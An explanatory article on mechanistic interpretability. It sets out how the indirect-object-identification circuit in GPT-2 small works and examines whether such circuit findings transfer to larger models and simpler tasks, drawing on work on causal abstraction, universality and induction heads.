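# Reusing interpretability findings across models by reduction to smaller models and simpler tasks

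## What does it mean to reuse an interpretability finding?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A typical result covers one model and one narrow task. Researchers find the parts of the network that matter for the task, work out what those parts do, and write the result down as a procedure that a person can follow. This work is slow, and most of it has to be repeated for each new model or task. If an explanation found in a small model also held for a large one, or an explanation of an easy task also covered a harder one, researchers could do the slow part once. Whether explanations carry over in this way is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to follow without some vocabulary and a worked example.

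### Transformers and circuits

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the "value" vectors from those positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

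Neither component overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output, so in simplified form:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its additive form among the properties that make transformers easier to analyze mechanistically, because researchers can ask what each component contributed to the total. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions where its weights are high and "writes" its output to the residual stream.

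A circuit is the set of components and connections in this computation that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the idea for image classifiers. In that paper, the components are features, which are directions in a layer's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve. Work on language models often uses coarser components, namely whole attention heads and MLP layers.

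Two interventions help establish whether a component belongs in a circuit. Activation patching runs the model on one input while replacing the component's activation with its value on another input. If the output changes, the component carried information that differs between the two inputs. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Whether to use zero or an average matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results when they set activations to zero, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and unrelated names, which removes information about which name a head carried but preserves the fact that it carried a name.

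### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

That paper is also the source of one of the most closely studied circuits in any language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In this task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

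A person could do the task by listing the names so far (John, Mary, John), striking out the one that occurs twice, and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does essentially this, with 26 of its 144 heads. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as directly to the logits or into the queries of particular later heads. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three random names in it. If swapping them in lowered the logit difference, the head had been carrying information about which name was which.

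The mechanism begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position to the residual stream. A second route provides the same information in two steps. At the word after the first "John", previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", induction heads match on that record and attend to the word that carries it. Induction heads were already known from repeated sequences, where after A B … A they raise the probability of B. In the IOI circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the earlier "John".

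The next step happens at the last token, "to". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from there to the second "John" and pass on the information that earlier heads wrote at that position. Their output enters the queries of the name-mover heads and shifts those heads' attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in this output, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name, by patching in outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when random. Position therefore has the larger effect. The formula's mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. With both signals reversed, the logit difference drops to −3.16, so the model prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

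Name-mover heads complete the task. With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output. They copy other names too. In a simulation where each head attended perfectly to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time for name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, make the name they attend to less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss from confident mistakes.

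To check whether they had missed any parts, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little while the name movers were intact, now supplied the name. They kept eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They suggest that the cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they do not test this.

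| Head class | Heads (layer.head, from zero) | Active at |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token, mainly when the name movers are out |

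### How good is the explanation?

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness. One ablates everything outside the circuit, runs what is left, and compares the result with the intact model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network, C the circuit on its own, ∅ the network with every component ablated, and m a measure of the behaviour, normally a logit difference. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Definitions vary between papers, and Wang and colleagues use the plain gap between m(N) and m(C). For the IOI circuit that gap is 0.46, which puts the circuit at 3.10 against the model's 3.56. If the fully ablated network prefers neither name, m(∅) is 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87.

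A high faithfulness score does not show that the explanation is right. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it scored better on faithfulness, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model. But ablating the name movers in both makes their results diverge, because the model has backup heads and the simple circuit does not. The 26-head circuit passes this test but fails a harder one, in which a search for the most damaging set of heads to remove found gaps of up to 3.09 between circuit and model. The explanation also assigns no role to the MLPs, even though ablating all of them after the first layer drives the logit difference to −1.1.

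A successful prediction supports this explanation. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in the same place had no such effect.

### Why each analysis starts from scratch

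The IOI study involved finding a circuit, which is a list of heads and connections, and interpreting it, which means saying what algorithm those heads carry out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats these as the two general stages of an analysis. To get from the list of 26 heads to descriptions involving duplicates and inhibition, researchers inspected attention patterns, measured copying and built special test sentences. Researchers can now pose the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem and leave much of it to software, but interpretation still takes a great deal of manual effort.

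Neither result transfers by default. "Head 9.6" identifies a head by its position in one particular model. A larger model has more layers and heads, and training doesn't tie a given function to a given position. A circuit is also specific to a task, since patching and ablation measure effects on a particular set of inputs, so a new task needs new inputs and a new search. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that directly influence the logits. Some of them did not attend to the two names, however, so the labels from GPT-2 small could not simply be reused.

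Researchers therefore usually repeat both stages for each new model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents its method as a way to avoid rerunning searches that use a lot of compute on each target model. They need more as models grow, and finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable in general. Barez and colleagues say that, besides computing power, the work takes researchers' time and slows iteration.

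### Two kinds of reduction

In the slides for their conference talk, Sun and Toneva describe the aim as reusing results instead of starting over for every new model. They call the method reduction, which means answering an interpretability question about one model or task by answering it for a simpler one that shares the mechanism.

A reduction can replace the model of interest with a smaller one. For example, to learn how Pythia-2.8B does IOI, one would study Pythia-160M instead. Both belong to Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes that share a training recipe, and the larger has about 17 times as many parameters. Sun and Toneva compared the models' internal representations and concluded that the two share an interpretation on this task, which agrees with an earlier circuit analysis by Tigges and colleagues.

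A reduction can also go to a simpler task. The obstacle here is as much conceptual as computational, because explaining how a model solves a task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for it by hand, and nobody can write an algorithm for predicting the next word of arbitrary text. Sun and Toneva looked for a part of next-word prediction that resembles an easier task. They found that GPT-2's processing when it identifies parts of speech, labelling a word as a noun, verb and so on, resembles its processing when it predicts closing brackets or the punctuation that ends a sentence. Predicting articles and prepositions showed no more resemblance than predicting tokens in general. This result is more modest than the one for Pythia, since it covers only a small part of next-token prediction and the resemblance is a matter of degree.

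The word "reduction" comes from computer science, where it means solving one problem by translating it into another. Multiplication reduces to squaring, for example, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

and so a machine that can square, add, subtract and halve can also multiply. The identity is provable, which makes the answer correct for every pair of numbers, and it specifies exactly how to turn the squares back into the product.

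In interpretability, nothing guarantees that two models, such as Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, do indirect object identification (IOI) in the same way. Researchers have to rely on evidence rather than proof that the two mechanisms are the same, such as heads with matching roles, matching responses to ablation, and similar representations. This evidence varies in strength, and some of it is weaker than it looks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) recounts a finding by Merullo and colleagues that in GPT-2 medium, the IOI circuit shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. This overlap may not justify reducing one task to the other, since it may show only that certain heads are useful for many tasks. The 2026 paper's own experiments found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and a set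 of grade-school science questions, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task. Sun and Toneva define sameness more strictly, requiring that any model that implements one interpretation also implements the other.

Carrying the answer back to the large model is also less tidy. Even with good evidence that both Pythia models detect the repeated name and suppress it, only the algorithm carries over, and anyone who wants to edit or monitor the large model's name movers must still locate them. A mistaken reduction is also hard to notice from the explanation alone, which can be clear but true only of the small model.

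### The universality hypothesis

Reusing a finding is unlikely to work if every training run arrives at a different solution. Reuse therefore relies on the universality hypothesis, which is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues stated this hypothesis in 2020 as the last of three deliberately speculative claims.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in image classifiers with four different architectures. They also found high-low frequency detectors in all four, which are units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. A couple of low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the standard ImageNet collection. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and explained that comparing features only by correlation could mislead. A fur detector and a detector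 for dogs' bodies would correlate closely because they respond to many of the same pictures, even though they are importantly different features. A convincing demonstration would require matching features across several layers of several models and finding the same pattern of weights between those features.

They also explained how the answer would affect research. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those stopped changing every year. There are also intermediate possibilities, in which only some lessons transfer between models.

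Studies of language models have since added support for the hypothesis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists IOI circuits that are consistent across Pythia sizes, and "successor heads", which map an item such as "Monday" to the next in its sequence and appear across model families. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge the weak form better supported because the similarity measures used to support the strong form have proved fragile. The weak form is enough in principle for reusing an interpretation, though Barez and colleagues warn that even then findings may depend on the model family and the task. Reusing anything finer, such as a direction in a model's activations, requires either the strong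 form to hold or a way to translate between the two models.

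## When do two models have the same mechanism?

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same mechanisms, but "the same" can mean at least four things. Two models may produce the same outputs, contain the same kinds of components, run the same algorithm, or have the same representations (the vectors of activations at their layers). Models can match in one respect and differ in another, as examples from the IOI task show.

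Models from both the GPT-2 and Pythia families can do this task, but their outputs alone don't show whether they share a mechanism. Sun and Toneva cite circuit analyses by Merullo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues, which found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and the Pythia models share a different one.

Two models can use the same algorithm even if their lists of components differ. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models need more components for IOI even where the interpretation stays constant. Models with matching lists may also use different algorithms. The induction heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, for example, serve as pointers instead of predicting the next token, and another model could connect the same types of head differently.

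Two models can perform the same computation with different representations. Sun and Toneva point out that a circuit's output stays the same if one changes the coordinates in which it stores an intermediate result and adjusts the functions around it to compensate. Researchers often allow for this by checking whether a linear transformation turns one model's vectors into the other's. Conversely, two models might store both names and their order in much the same way, while only one of them uses that information to pick the right name.

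### Trott's five axes

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) asks what researchers could infer about other models from a finding about one. Trott gives an example in a blog post on the paper, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Suppose researchers find two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns. They shouldn't expect heads with the same numbers to do this in other models, or even in the same model retrained from different random starting weights. A broader claim might still generalize, and Trott proposes five axes along which it could.

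| Axis | What the two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Removing the adjective–noun heads changes both models' behaviour in similar ways |
| Developmental | The point in training when the mechanism appears | The heads emerge in both models after about 2 billion tokens of training text |
| Positional | The layer, either by number or by relative depth | The heads sit halfway through the stack in both models |
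| Relational | Connections to other components | In both models, induction heads work together with previous-token heads |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Heads with this function have weights in the same region in both models |

Induction heads match across models on most of these axes. Trott cites evidence that they appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they are by definition part of a two-head circuit. He knows of no study that has tested them on the configurational axis. A mechanism can also match on one axis but not another. In Trott's own comparison of Pythia models trained from different random seeds, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at consistent times but in varying layers.

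Trott considers the objection that sharing a function is enough to make two circuits the same. He agrees that function is probably the only axis they must share, but defends the other axes as sources of extra confidence and as ways to describe how circuits differ. However, his functional standard is easy to meet. He notes, with a comparison to evolutionary biology, that different systems often perform the same computation in different ways. Two circuits could both pass a test for "finds the repeated name" while using different steps to find it.

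### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

To say that two models run the same algorithm, we first need a way to tell whether a network runs a given algorithm. The leading approach is causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's internal variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, test a simple algorithm for IOI. Its one internal variable records whether the names in the completed sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, where A is the first name to appear and B is the second. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The sentence about John and Mary has the pattern ABAB (John, Mary, John, Mary), so the answer is "Mary".

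The test copies this variable's value from a second sentence into the algorithm's run on the first. If the second sentence has the pattern ABBA, such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to", the algorithm's output changes to "John". The test then makes the corresponding change in the network, replacing the part of its hidden state that is supposed to store the pattern with the value from the network's run on the second sentence. If the network's output also changes to "John", the two agree on this trial. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials on which they agree, and an IIA of 1 is a perfect match.

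The network has no part labelled "pattern", so researchers have to look for one. They use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the algorithm's variable. If h is the hidden state on the first sentence and h₂ the state on the second, the swap produces

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h₂))

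If φ leaves the state unchanged, the coordinates are individual neurons. If φ is linear, they are directions in activation space, and if it is non-linear, they can be almost any function of the activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ by gradient descent to make the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts as often as possible.

Two results from 2025 show that more than one algorithm can pass this test for the same network, so the test doesn't give "same algorithm" a clear meaning.

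### One network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked uniqueness on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, for example

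x XOR y = (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

x XOR y = (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

so it is reasonable to ask which construction the network uses, and where.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible sub-network on its own and keeping the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing which of its activation values count as 0 and which as 1. This step allows a lot of freedom. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the cut-off lies between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it lies between 1 and 2. They discarded choices that were inconsistent with every reading of a later neuron. This left an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

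They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for sets of neurons that matched them with an IIA of 1. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 such mappings in total.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the 159 mappings must differ only in placement, since there were just two algorithms. Differences in placement matter little for reusing an interpretation, because the location changes from model to model anyway. The hundreds of interpretations for a single circuit are a bigger problem. A researcher could pick one of them for the source model and another for the target, and conclude that the mechanisms differ even though both interpretations fit both models.

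The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained further networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates, because there were too many circuits to check and the search covered only the sparser ones. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates.

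Whether this carries over to language models is unclear. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

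On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It is good enough if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour, even if other explanations do so equally well. That may be acceptable for work on a single model, but it is harder to accept when comparing two, because saying they have the same explanation means little when each has thousands of explanations.

### Alignment maps that are too powerful

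The number of matching algorithms also depends on how complicated φ may be. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
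- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If the hidden state identifies the input, a complicated enough φ can calculate from it any variable that any algorithm might use. And if every output can be produced by some hidden state, then after a swap φ⁻¹ can return a hidden state that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, φ performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

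Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They trained alignment maps between the ABAB–ABBA algorithm and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160M and 410M models had learned IOI, but a non-linear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. It reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights. The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

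A linear map gave a more believable result. Its score rose roughly in line with the 410M model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the model encodes the pattern linearly, though they find that conclusion tempting. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that it too can learn some of the task.

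The choice of map also affects claims about location, Trott's positional axis, which can hold for one kind of map and fail for another. On a simpler task, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a linear map, the network's match with an algorithm that checks each pair separately got much worse in the third layer, as if the network no longer represented the two results separately there. With a non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

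There are two reasons not to give up on causal abstraction altogether. First, the proof shows that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. On the same task, an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step never got above roughly 50% with any map Sutter and colleagues used. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. Second, and more usefully, the IOI map failed when they tested it on names it wasn't trained on. Such a map has probably memorised its training names, so testing on new inputs can expose at least some false matches.

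The dilemma in the paper's title remains. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. They offer no general rule for choosing a point between these extremes and recommend deciding case by case.

### Comparing sets of implementations

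Sun and Toneva accept that one circuit can have many interpretations and that many circuits can implement one interpretation. They compare two interpretations by comparing all the possible implementations of each, rather than trying to pick the right pairing of circuit and interpretation.

Sun and Toneva start with a causal model, which consists of an input, a set of variables, and a function for each variable that computes it from the input and earlier variables. The ABAB–ABBA algorithm is a causal model with one variable for the pattern and one for the answer. A neural network is also a causal model, and its level of detail depends on whether the variables are, for example, whole attention heads or single neurons. The coarsest option is what they call the trivial causal model, which has a single variable, the output, computed directly from the input. In these terms, a circuit is a causal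 model with numerical variables that reproduces the network's output on the task.

One causal model abstracts another if an alignment links them. An alignment is a map π from groups of variables in the detailed model to single variables in the simpler one that meets two conditions. First, translating the detailed model's values through π must give the simpler model's values. Second, changing a variable in the detailed model and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simpler model. An interpretation of a circuit is an abstraction whose output stays within some tolerance η of the circuit's output. This definition ties every interpretation to a particular set of variables, so Sun and Toneva avoid the word "algorithm", which suggests something that exists independently of any level of detail.

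We fix an architecture, a tolerance and a class Π of permitted alignments, and let the network's weights vary. An implementation of A is a choice of weights that gives a circuit with A as an interpretation under at least one alignment in Π. The distance d between two implementations measures how much their variables differ in value on the task's inputs.

Two interpretations are equivalent to within ε if their sets of implementations, P and Q, are less than ε apart. The measure here is the Hausdorff distance. For each member of P, find the distance to the nearest member of Q, and keep the largest of these distances. Do the same from Q to P, and take the larger of the two results:

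d_H(P, Q) = max( max over p of min over q of d(p, q), max over q of min over p of d(p, q) )

(For infinite sets, suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima.) The framework's second quantity, interpretive compression, is the largest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation, which is the diameter of the set of those implementations.

As a toy example, suppose that each implementation is a point on a line, and that interpretation A₁ has the implementations P = {0, 2, 3} and interpretation A₂ has Q = {2, 3, 7}.

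| From | Distance to the nearest point in the other set | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| P = {0, 2, 3} | 0 → 2 is 2; 2 → 2 is 0; 3 → 3 is 0 | 2 |
| Q = {2, 3, 7} | 2 → 2 is 0; 3 → 3 is 0; 7 → 3 is 4 | 4 |

The Hausdorff distance is 4. The diameters are 3 − 0 = 3 for P and 7 − 2 = 5 for Q. The points 2 and 3 belong to both sets, so they represent circuits that both interpretations describe correctly, which is the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. Someone who looked only at circuit 2 could not tell A₁ from A₂. The sets still differ because A₂ allows a circuit at 7, which is 4 away from the nearest circuit A₁ allows.

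Now suppose we make both interpretations vaguer, until each fits all four circuits. Both sets are then {0, 2, 3, 7}, so the Hausdorff distance is 0 and A₁ and A₂ count as equivalent. But the diameter has grown to 7, which means very different circuits share an interpretation. So we can infer more about the underlying circuits from equivalence when compression is low.

Sun and Toneva describe the two extremes. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one alignment is allowed, it has exactly one implementation and no compression, and an equivalent interpretation must have exactly the same weights. If the interpretation is the trivial causal model and every alignment is allowed, every circuit implements it and compression is maximal. Raising the tolerance η has a similar effect to the second extreme, because every interpretation fits every circuit once η is large enough.

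The distance d applies only to implementations with the same variables, so to compare models of different sizes, one has to express both interpretations in the architecture of one of the models. The choice of model may affect the result. Sun and Toneva suggest using the circuit with the least compression that can implement both interpretations. Nobody can list all the implementations for real networks, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity, calculated from the similarity of representations.

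### Leaving the level of detail open

Sun and Toneva prove that we cannot leave the level of detail open and say that two models share an algorithm if their interpretations match at some level. Their Theorem E.1 concerns any two models that give the same outputs on a task, and it has three parts.

The first part abstracts each model to the trivial causal model, which has only an input and an output. Since the two models give the same outputs, their abstractions are identical. For IOI, one model might remove the repeated name while another sorts sentences into ABAB and ABBA, and this difference shows up only if the abstractions include variables for the intermediate steps.

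The second part constructs a third model that runs both circuits side by side and averages their outputs. The average equals each circuit's own output, so the third model behaves exactly like the other two. Each original circuit is an abstraction of the third model, obtained by ignoring the other circuit. So a common implementation isn't evidence of a common algorithm either.

The third part applies to circuits with at least one unused variable, which Sun and Toneva allow because they don't require circuits to be minimal. They show that a one-to-one translation then exists directly between the two circuits, at full detail. The translation works because any list of real numbers can be packed into a single real number without losing information. Roughly, the packing interleaves digits, so 0.15 and 0.27 become 0.1257. One can then store all of one circuit's intermediate results in the other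 circuit's unused variable, where they have no effect. This translation meets the formal conditions but gives no information about how either model works, and only a restriction on the permitted alignments can exclude it.

If the level of detail is unspecified, "same algorithm" means only "same outputs". The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest the same conclusion when the alignment maps are unrestricted, since even an untrained network can then appear to run the algorithm. Anyone claiming that two models share a mechanism therefore has to specify both the level of detail and the allowed alignment maps. For example, the claim "Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B do IOI in the same way" is incomplete unless we know whether the variables are whole attention heads or single neurons, and whether the alignment maps are linear or more flexible. Congruity scores need the same information. Sun and Toneva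 explain that the level at which congruity compares two models depends entirely on which interventions a researcher uses to generate the implementations.

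## Do circuits found in small models recur in larger ones?

Comparing models within one family comes close to isolating the effect of size, because their training data and recipe are nearly the same. Most such comparisons date from 2022 to 2024. They treat whole attention heads as components, sort them by role, and check whether the same roles appear in a larger model and feed into one another in the same order. This analysis is coarse and leaves the MLPs mostly unexplained.

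### Induction heads from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

The earliest of these comparisons is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Six others formed a "full-scale" series, from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The paper defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the same test could be used at every size. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

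Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss (the negative log of the probability given to the right token) at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The final difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. One-layer models never improved much, because an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

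Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too, and two-layer models improved earlier. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads and found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads. However, they ran no ablations on the full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each, so the heads forming at the same time as the improvement is weaker evidence there. They describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as causal for small models and correlational for large ones.

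The heads in the largest model also did more than the definition requires. One that passed the test on random tokens also tracked translations. Given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the next word's counterpart in an earlier version. Another that passed the test also recognised categories. In a list of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. "Copies what came next last time" is therefore an accurate but incomplete description of these heads, and a researcher who had studied only small models might not have looked for more.

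Heads that fit the same behavioural definition can also use different mechanisms. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, a previous-token head writes information about each token at the next position, and the induction head matches the current token against that information. In GPT-2 they saw signs of a second method, in which an earlier head looks up the position of the previous copy of the current token, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The models they trained can't use this method because those models don't add positional information to the residual stream. Finding induction heads in models of two sizes therefore shows that the heads share a function, but whether they share a mechanism has to be checked separately. Olsson and colleagues also caution against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude in model size. Larger models have more heads, so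 other combinations of heads could form at the same time as induction heads and account for much of the in-context learning.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and medium

A year later, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a whole circuit recurs in a larger model, as a by-product of the work in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to compare IOI with a second task that GPT-2 small does badly, so they moved to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first had to repeat the IOI analysis there, using the same path patching as Wang and colleagues. On all 1,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

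They report that all the components from the smaller model are active in the larger one. The head numbers are all different, but the roles come in the same order. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and layers 12 and 13 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, and the main name movers come later in both. This is a closer match than Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 medium had suggested.

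One role did change in the larger model. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as hedging. GPT-2 medium has one active negative head, 19.1, and it attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. Lowering that name's logit helps the model, so the label "hedging" does not fit this head, which Merullo and colleagues found contributed more to the logit difference than any other. The head is also influenced by a mostly different set of heads than the name movers are. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have the capacity to control the two kinds of head separately, but they did not test this.

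The comparison covers only two model sizes, the larger with roughly three times as many parameters as the smaller. Merullo and colleagues patched only the paths between attention heads, as the original study did, so their replication also leaves out the MLPs.

### One algorithm across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison in both model size and training time. They searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers saved of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. For the 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameter models, they measured only task performance because the circuit search would have required too much computing power.

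There were four tasks, all simple enough for small models:

- IOI
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are"

At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection in the model would reduce performance, without having to test the connections one by one. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

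Models of all sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with Olsson and colleagues' earlier result, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, more parameters did not speed up learning. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model.

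The heads that performed a given role changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function late in training, as head 11.0 grew stronger in the same role. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout. A list of heads can therefore become outdated even within one model, if its developers continue to train it.

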